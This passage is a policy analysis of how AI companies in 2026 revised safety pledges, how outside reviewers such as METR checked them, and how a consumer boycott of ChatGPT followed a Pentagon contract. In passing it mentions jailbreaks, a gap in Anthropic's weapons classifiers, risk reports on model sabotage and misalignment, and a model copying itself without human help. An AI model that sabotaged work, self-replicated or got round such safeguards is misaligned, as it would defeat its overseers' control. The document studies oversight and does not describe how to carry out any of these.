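But Meta may have had other reasons. The institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Part of the improvement is also automatic, because answering the survey counts towards the score. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D-plus to D-minus.

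These explanations are hard to separate without a comparison group like the one economists had in Indonesia. The index covers most of the leading AI developers, and nobody has measured the same practices at similar companies that the institute left out. If the institute graded a few companies privately for a year before publishing their results, it could start to see whether publication makes a difference.

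xAI's record suggests that a company can ignore a bad grade. It dropped from fourth to seventh, got an F and stopped answering the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the failing grade, but no penalty is visible from outside. Two months later xAI signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

A longer series of scores shows an improvement that did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much AI developers disclose about their models, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes in which companies and questions the index covers. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 over the same period, so large improvements are possible.

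Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. If that is right, grading may discourage a well-known company from falling far behind its peers, but it won't do much to stop them all from becoming less open together.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check promises to publish something or offer something to the public. They can see whether a framework exists, read a company's description of its model, test whether the model's images carry a hidden mark, or read the terms of a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. In 2024 Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules.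 The White House commitment was worded so loosely that even these schemes arguably complied. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with bounties that covered catastrophic risks. Critics had been able to identify exactly what was missing, but that does not prove that their criticism caused the change.

Outsiders can see only part of how companies test their models. A company can announce that it tested a model and name the outside experts who helped, but readers usually can't tell how hard the testers tried or what they were not allowed to see. It also matters whether external testing finishes before the company starts using the model widely itself. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of a model finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed this timing, so OpenAI's rivals may have done the same or worse without attracting criticism.

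Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company guards its model weights, watches for spies among its staff or decides whether a model in training has become too dangerous. The institute says it can't assess spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume their official statements are truthful. Full disclosure would be a poor solution, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker.

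A reviewer with access to a company's internal information could check these promises and publish only a verdict. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers examine whether companies follow their own frameworks, and reports that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Without these reviews, the public depends on a company's own account even when the company behaves well. Several developers have delayed or restricted a model after testing it themselves, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, but outsiders can't tell how often a company found a similar problem and released the model anyway.

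Governments can also check whether companies have kept promises to give them access to models. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute's staff must have known which models they had been able to test, but no contract or law let them demand access to the rest.

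## How AI companies rewrote their promises to pause

Researchers grade AI companies' conduct against the promises in force at the time. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading companies changed those promises, including the pledge to pause, which would require the greatest sacrifice to keep.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the best to study because it came first and the company publishes old versions alongside new ones. Anthropic called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its safety policy in a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies (Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*).

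### Anthropic's pledge in 2023 and 2026

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous their abilities were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. The table compares that version with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
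|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "commit to pause the scaling" if safeguards fall behind | Delay only under stated conditions about competitors |
| Careless rivals | Their dangerous models do not make Anthropic's acceptable | "cannot commit" to industry-wide standards "unilaterally" |
| Future safeguards | Define each level's tests before training models at the level below | Make a "strong argument" for safety, with no fixed list of controls |
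| Money | Manage "plans and finances to support a pause" | No equivalent promise |
| Safety goals | Commitments | Mostly "public goals", which Anthropic grades itself |
| Disclosure | Publish test results "where possible" | Risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy still contains two conditional pledges to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the model's risks are contained. In that case, Anthropic would have to match those competitors' safeguards before going ahead.

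Neither pledge covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Both also depend on evidence about what rivals are doing in private, and Anthropic does not have to stop if it lacks that evidence.

The new version makes a much weaker promise to stop, but it commits Anthropic to telling the public more and adds other obligations. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it has to explain that reasoning and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The trust may be a weak check, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from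 raising safety concerns.

### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic wrote that its test results were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies finished.

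Anthropic also blamed politics, since the US government had come to prioritise competitiveness over safety. It doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to pass them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

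These reasons rested on an argument about competition. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Anthropic had considered much of this in 2023, when it wrote that using other companies' dangerous models to justify its own could lead to a "race to the bottom". It said it would loosen the pledge substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It also warned that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs. So the difficulty of the safeguards was a reason for the pledge, and can't have surprised the company much.

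Anthropic also acknowledged in February 2026 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused alone. It gave up the pledge before learning how much keeping it would harm the company.

The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason, because Anthropic discovered it by trying to follow the policy. But it doesn't clearly support a weaker pledge. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed an earlier threshold, it added the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have promised to keep doing that whenever it was unsure.

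### Similar changes at other companies

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, though it allowed other precautions instead. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

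OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These terms rule out a secret adjustment, but OpenAI alone decides whether a public one meets them. The framework still contained a pause pledge for models at the "Critical" level of risk.

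Meta's February 2025 framework called for development to stop if a model posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. The AI Safety Index's reviewers later criticised Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for weakening their pledges.

Clauses about competitors make each company's promise depend partly on the least careful company in the industry. If that company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its requirements, and Google DeepMind can then cite both companies as a reason to relax its own. A campaign that persuades three companies to behave well may achieve little if a fourth ignores it. The Bangladesh Accord had no such clause, so brands that signed it were still obliged to the unions to have their suppliers' factories repaired, even though Walmart and Gap had refused to join.

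### What the changes cost

It is hard to find any customers that Anthropic lost by dropping its pledge. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The loss that quarter came from the cost of computing power, not from a collapse in sales. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the same quarter, but that was more than four months after the rewrite. Some customers may still have left over the rewrite, because we can't tell from total revenue how much Anthropic would have earned otherwise. Its dispute with the Pentagon at about the same time makes the effect even harder to isolate.

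Investors do not seem to have minded the rewrite either. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, but that was seven months after the rewrite, too late to be good evidence of a reaction to it.

Officials imposed no visible penalty, and the White House included Anthropic in its safety accord that September. Members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August in response to a series of security incidents at AI companies, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. No loss of customers, staff or funding can be traced to the changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The clearest consequence for any of the four companies was criticism from people who read safety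 frameworks closely.

But keeping the pledge had become much more expensive. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, and the company would presumably owe some of that even during a pause. In 2023 it had promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause. Competition explains part of the change, but Anthropic chose to sign those contracts. It also adopted a business plan that is harder to reconcile with a pause, which Mowshowitz describes as using AI to build better AI.

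### Why rewriting is harder to punish than breaking

Campaigners can accuse a company of breaking its word only when its conduct contradicts a promise. Once the company has rewritten the promise, the contradiction disappears. Campaigners then have to argue that the old promise was better, which is more complicated to explain to a customer or a journalist.

No law stopped Anthropic from changing its policy, and the company had said from the start that it would. In 2023 it compared writing the policy to "building the airplane while flying it", and it set out a procedure for changes that required board approval and publication. Shoppers would have found it much easier to condemn Nike for paying less than the legal minimum wage than for amending its code of conduct through a published procedure.

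The policy also changed gradually. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had crowded out other work. Under the revised policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would lead to further tests, where previously it would have triggered stricter safeguards. But the same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so a critic who opposed the whole revision would have opposed some improvements.

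In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version was a much clearer break from that commitment and drew more criticism. Anthropic had released four more versions by July.

Companies can also defend revising a promise on the grounds that they have learned more since making it, and sometimes they are right. If a test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, a company that must pause whenever a model fails the test will pause for no good reason and may miss the real danger. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly what models would be able to do three years later. A rule against all revision would have forced Anthropic to keep its early mistakes and discouraged other companies from making specific promises.

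Campaigners therefore need a way to tell whether a company is correcting a promise or retreating from it. Anthropic says it will try not to lower its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That is the right distinction, but outsiders can't easily check a company's motives. A waiting period would be easier to enforce. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. If the old promise had to stay in force for, say, six months after a change was announced, staff, customers and officials would have time to object while the company was still bound by it.

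### When a framework did constrain a company

Anthropic cites its third safety level, ASL-3, as an example of the policy working. To comply, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 and has said that the cost was reasonable. The promise probably sped up the work, although Anthropic is the only source for that, and a company worried about such weapons might have built the classifiers anyway.

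The safeguards also had a flaw that nobody outside Anthropic seems to have noticed. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The disclosure came in a risk report of the kind introduced by version 3.0, so the weaker policy revealed a failure to carry out the older one properly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits being wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because they contain a lot of new information, some alarming, that Anthropic did not have to release.

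OpenAI provides the strongest case of a framework stopping work. In its Preparedness Framework, it promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, outside experts suggested that OpenAI might already have passed that level (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026)).

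On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, models improve by trial and error. OpenAI used the pause to secure and test its research systems. The company said its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it did smaller-scale training and gathered more evidence that the model was safe, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

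Accounts differ on whether the model, called Astra, had received a Critical rating for its hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company could not rule this out, which is closer to Help Net Security's description of "preliminary evidence". The more cautious version is probably right.

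OpenAI lost time because of the halt, and it expected its new security controls to add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. If it acted while still unsure that Astra had crossed the threshold, it was more careful than its promise required. But it kept training at a smaller scale, so it did not stop all development.

It is less clear whether the framework caused the halt. OpenAI had just faced an embarrassing security failure and public accusations, and Congress was paying attention. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the hack, though it agreed that the hack had shown how urgent they were. The written threshold may have mattered mostly because it gave already worried critics a specific standard to cite.

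OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There was a reasonable case for an update, since most of the document dated from 2023, but the company began revising its pause pledge in the same summer that the pledge first became hard to keep.

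### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, because new dangers might then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July 2026, the company had changed the threshold to apply if it would "observe or expect" a doubling of its overall pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

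The new test compares the pace with, among other things, the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had made without much help from AI. That may be harder to reach than an average over several years. But the word "expect" lets the company act on a forecast, which could make the threshold easier to cross. It can therefore be difficult to tell whether a revision like this weakens a policy.

In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the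 threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic would have had to pause after crossing a threshold like this unless the next level's safeguards were ready. Under the current policy, it instead plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and report on the results subject to outside review. These are substantial tasks, but the company can continue training while it does them. In its filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

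### What inside access adds

METR had already looked at some of the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR did not ask for access to the unreleased models and did not receive it.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of its team judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October.

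METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating the company's progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and Anthropic added in the private version that the true figure was plausibly above two. The public statement was accurate, but METR concluded that it understated the acceleration.

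METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also says Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold by then, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The disagreement was about emphasis and does not prove that the company hid a breach. It still mattered, because a reader who sees "less than a factor of two" may imagine 1.3, and a company at 1.97 has almost no time left to prepare.

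The public could not have found this discrepancy through a boycott or an opinion poll, because it never saw the private version of the report. Public information could even have misled people about the wider trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace, but the scores of the unreleased models ruled that out.

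Reviewers have also influenced what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) reviewed a February draft of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised draft that Anthropic sent in March. It followed much the same process for part of the February risk report, and in May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. A company is more likely to correct a weak argument when the reader can see the evidence behind it.

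But Anthropic decides which evidence the reviewers may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing them might have made the race more dangerous. METR acknowledged that, as a result, readers have to rely on its judgment more than they ideally would.

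Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted even stricter terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected better terms in future. Even so, a company that can choose its inspectors and block their findings has much of the control that made factory audits unreliable.

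METR's work did make it easier for others to apply pressure. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic made its own declaration four days later. The timing does not prove that METR prompted it, because the company had already written in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

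METR could not make Anthropic slow down or release the evidence it had removed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report, which reviewers and angry customers cannot do.

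## The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, customers turned against a different AI company, OpenAI, over a military contract. Of the AI cases, the ChatGPT boycott looks most like the consumer campaigns against Nike and Gap. It also left better records of what customers did, because research firms track app downloads daily and economists can follow card payments.

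### A refusal and a rival's deal

In early 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court ruling. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

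The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that officials usually apply to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

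Altman had supported Anthropic's stand before signing OpenAI's deal, which he said contained the same core protections. Many users did not believe him. They spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude.

A youth-led campaign called QuitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT and boycott OpenAI. By June its complaints had grown to include the company's power and ambitions (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). It also objected to political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, and $25 million to a group that campaigns against AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Someone who cancelled that spring could have been objecting to any of these.

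### What OpenAI changed

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new contract language. The table compares it with the passages the company first released, all of which appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | First version | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
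| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Deliberate tracking with it banned |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Intelligence work had to follow existing law | Pentagon says they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |

The line about purchased data closed a gap in the first version, which mentioned only "private information". As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out, that wording could have left the Pentagon free to buy Americans' location, browsing and financial records from data brokers and have the model analyse them.

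Other gaps remained. The new clauses ban surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", so an official could argue that searching a huge dataset is not deliberate tracking of anyone in it. Neither new clause includes the assurance about the NSA, which OpenAI reports only as something the department "affirmed". The Pentagon also writes some of the policies on when a weapon needs human control. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to those policies as they stood at signing, so the department could not loosen the limits by rewriting them later.

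The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations raised more questions about how far the company would go along with the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said on social media that the update addressed legitimate questions about the original wording. But he also wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar.

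OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks these terms. Unions could enforce the Bangladesh Accord, but nothing OpenAI has published lets the Americans whom this contract protects from surveillance enforce it. They would also struggle to find out about a breach on a classified network.

The timing is good evidence that the public reaction caused the amendment. Altman approached the Pentagon to reopen the contract, and told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The customers' influence is harder to judge, because journalists, civil liberties advocates and some OpenAI staff were objecting at the same time.

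The change also cost OpenAI little. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the official was being candid, the Pentagon gave up something it had not planned to do, and OpenAI kept the contract. Public pressure achieved a quick result here partly because neither side had to make much of a sacrifice. (Axios also reported that nobody had formally signed the new language when OpenAI announced it.)

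### What the app figures mean

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), it estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, to nearly four times Friday's number. This figure compares daily uninstalls and does not show what share of its users OpenAI lost.

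The share of users OpenAI lost depends on how many people delete the app on an ordinary day, which Sensor Tower did not publish. If 1 in every 1,000 users usually does, about 4 in 1,000 would have deleted it that Saturday. Sensor Tower also found that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level over the previous month. On the same assumption, 12 users in 1,000 would have deleted the app over those four days, 8 more than usual, and OpenAI would have lost less than 1 percent of its American app users to the boycott.

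Downloads measure new interest in an app. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14 percent on Friday, then fell 13 percent on Saturday and a further 5 percent on Sunday. That left them 17 percent below Friday's level, but only about 6 percent lower than on Thursday, before the deal.

Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, rising 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday. On 2 March Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Spending inside the Claude app also rose, by 28 percent and then 25 percent, which is better evidence of commitment than a free download. Friday's rise cannot have been a reaction to OpenAI's deal, which Altman announced late that day. Some of Claude's new customers were evidently rewarding Anthropic for its refusal or had heard of it for the first time.

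Claude's percentages look dramatic partly because its audience was small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large, so if 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, OpenAI would hardly have noticed, while Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent.

Daily use also changed less than the headlines suggested. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but was only 2 percent lower than the week before. Many people presumably use ChatGPT less at weekends anyway. Worldwide, daily use rose 3 percent on Monday.

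Reviews changed the most, with one-star ratings of ChatGPT up 775 percent on Saturday. A bad review takes a minute to write, and the reviewer can keep using the app. OpenAI still had reason to worry about the ratings, because people choosing an app can see them.

### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, and by June Everything-PR had reported the campaign's claim that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. The participant count measures interest in the campaign, since people can take part without having a subscription to cancel. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check how many people kept their pledges.

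Egan, Russel and colleagues studied anonymous card records covering 174 million American consumers in *Competition in Generative AI* (2026). In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers were paying for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and 2.4 percent were paying OpenAI. Among roughly 270 million American adults, 2.4 percent is about 6.5 million people.

If all the pledges had come from those subscribers and been kept, OpenAI would have lost about a tenth of its paying American customers. Nearly all subscribers paid $30 a month or less, so losing 700,000 of them would have cost OpenAI at most about $250 million a year. That is slightly more than the $200 million that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives as the maximum value of the Pentagon deal, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) gives that figure for a one-year contract from June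 2025.

The real loss was probably far smaller. Most chatbot users don't pay, so many pledges must have come from people whose departure cost OpenAI little. Others would have cancelled soon anyway. Egan and colleagues estimate that providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year. Even at the top of that range, about 3.5 million of OpenAI's American subscribers would leave in a year without any campaign.

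These estimates are rough. The researchers left out months in which a person made fewer than 20 card transactions, and their data do not cover free users or employer-paid accounts, according to Nordqvist's *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) puts the share of Americans who pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at 4.5 percent. Even on that figure, more than nine in ten had no subscription to cancel.

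### After the first week

By the end of May, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market had fallen to 46.4 percent, by one estimate. The boycott doesn't explain all of the decline, because ChatGPT had already been losing share for months. The app analytics firm Apptopia reported in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57 to 42 percent in the United States between August 2025 and February 2026, and from 73 to 57 percent worldwide. Almost all of that drop came before the Pentagon deal.

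The May figure is hard to compare with these. It looks like a steep fall since February next to Apptopia's worldwide figure, but a recovery next to the American one. A falling share also does not necessarily mean fewer users when the whole market is growing. ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users.

Google's Gemini gained most from ChatGPT's decline. Its American share roughly doubled to 25 percent over the same six months, and its worldwide share rose from 9 to 25 percent. Apptopia attributes this growth to Google's ability to build Gemini into Android phones and its search engine. The rise began the previous summer, before the boycott over military work, so the boycott does not explain it.

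Claude was already rising too. It ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January and had reached 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. It later entered the top ten. Apptopia concluded that Claude's success owed more to a better product and paid promotion than to sympathy over the Pentagon, but its monthly data ended in February, so it had little evidence about what followed the boycott. Claude's earlier growth had other causes, but the dispute probably gave it the final push to number one.

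In March and April, Claude received a burst of app-store reviews. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) notes that these months also brought major new features and changes to the limits on free use. By April, 0.5 percent of American consumers were paying Anthropic, about a fifth of the share paying OpenAI. Anthropic's share had grown in recent months, but Nordqvist reports that payments to the company grew rapidly after it released a new model, which again makes the boycott's effect hard to isolate.

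Card records could give a better answer. A researcher could use difference-in-differences to compare the change in cancellations at OpenAI after 28 February with the change at Google over the same weeks, and check how many of those who left had come back by summer. The published findings on retention and switching do not answer that question.

### Does easy switching help a boycott?

A boycott is easier to join when there is a good substitute, and very few people had to give up anything important to leave ChatGPT. Claude and Gemini do most of what ChatGPT does, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing users' saved information from other chatbots. Egan and colleagues found that customers increasingly treat the services as interchangeable and care much less about which company they use than about having AI at all. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant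 Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that in June four out of five American users had tried a second assistant.

OpenAI was also unusually vulnerable to a consumer boycott, because consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of its revenue at the start of 2026, compared with about 20 percent of Anthropic's. Free users also matter to OpenAI's revenue now that ChatGPT carries advertising.

But customers who can leave easily can also return easily. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases, so a company that has angered its customers can hope to win many of them back with its next model, without changing the conduct that angered them.

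High turnover also means that a company loses less money when a subscriber leaves. If subscribers pay annually and the same fraction r renews each year, the average new subscriber pays for 1 ÷ (1 − r) years. That is 1.8 years at 45 percent retention and 1.25 years at 20 percent. A business that kept 90 percent of its customers each year would expect ten years of payments from each, so it would lose far more if campaigners drove one away.

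Easy switching probably made the ChatGPT boycott larger and shorter. A large, short boycott may be enough when campaigners want something a company can do in a weekend, such as amending a contract, but it's much less useful for enforcing a promise that costs the company money every year.

Easy switching also works against the most expensive safety promises. If a company holds back a powerful model because the safeguards are not finished, its customers have a reason to try a rival's new one. In the model from the first section, easy switching therefore raises the cost of keeping a pause pledge as well as the cost of breaking it. The card data suggest that customers respond to new models every time, but to a scandal only if they hear about it and care.

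### Trust four months later

Zou's June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants offers some evidence on whether the dispute changed how people saw the companies. Among respondents who ranked both products in a comparison, 59 percent ranked Claude as more trustworthy than ChatGPT and 66 percent ranked it as more trustworthy than Gemini.

Of the people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. ChatGPT and Gemini did better among their own non-users, at 54 and 60 percent respectively. If the Pentagon dispute had given Anthropic a strong reputation with the wider public, more of Claude's non-users should have trusted Claude.

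The survey cannot show whether trust changed, because Zou had no earlier results to compare it with. It also cannot show whether using Claude made people trust it or whether people who already trusted Anthropic moved to Claude, as some surely did in March. ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58 percent of users, and Claude was the main assistant for 7 percent.

Zou also found that more than 80 percent of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. People who did know used more privacy tools, and the difference was larger than the one associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is a correlation about privacy, so it may not apply to boycotts. But it fits the events of March, when people who had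 heard a simple story about a contract also had instructions for what to do about it.

### What the boycott was about

The boycott was a response to a decision that many customers disliked, not to a broken safety promise. OpenAI announced the decision itself, so nobody had to uncover it. The episode is therefore evidence only that customers can punish a company once they know what it has done.

Customers also did not choose the company with the best record of keeping its promises. Claude reached the top of the app store four days after the Anthropic policy that dropped its pause pledge took effect. Some new customers may have known about the change and thought the stand against the Pentagon mattered more, but many had probably never heard of the pledge. A refusal to help spy on Americans is much easier to explain in a sentence than a revised appendix on competitors' safeguards.

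Anthropic did military work too, so customers who left OpenAI because they opposed any military use of AI had not found a company that agreed with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports that until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic was the only one of its peers approved for classified military systems, where it worked with Palantir and other contractors. Amodei argued against fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI was not reliable enough for them. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, blamed Anthropic for helping create the problem by exaggerating what its technology could do.

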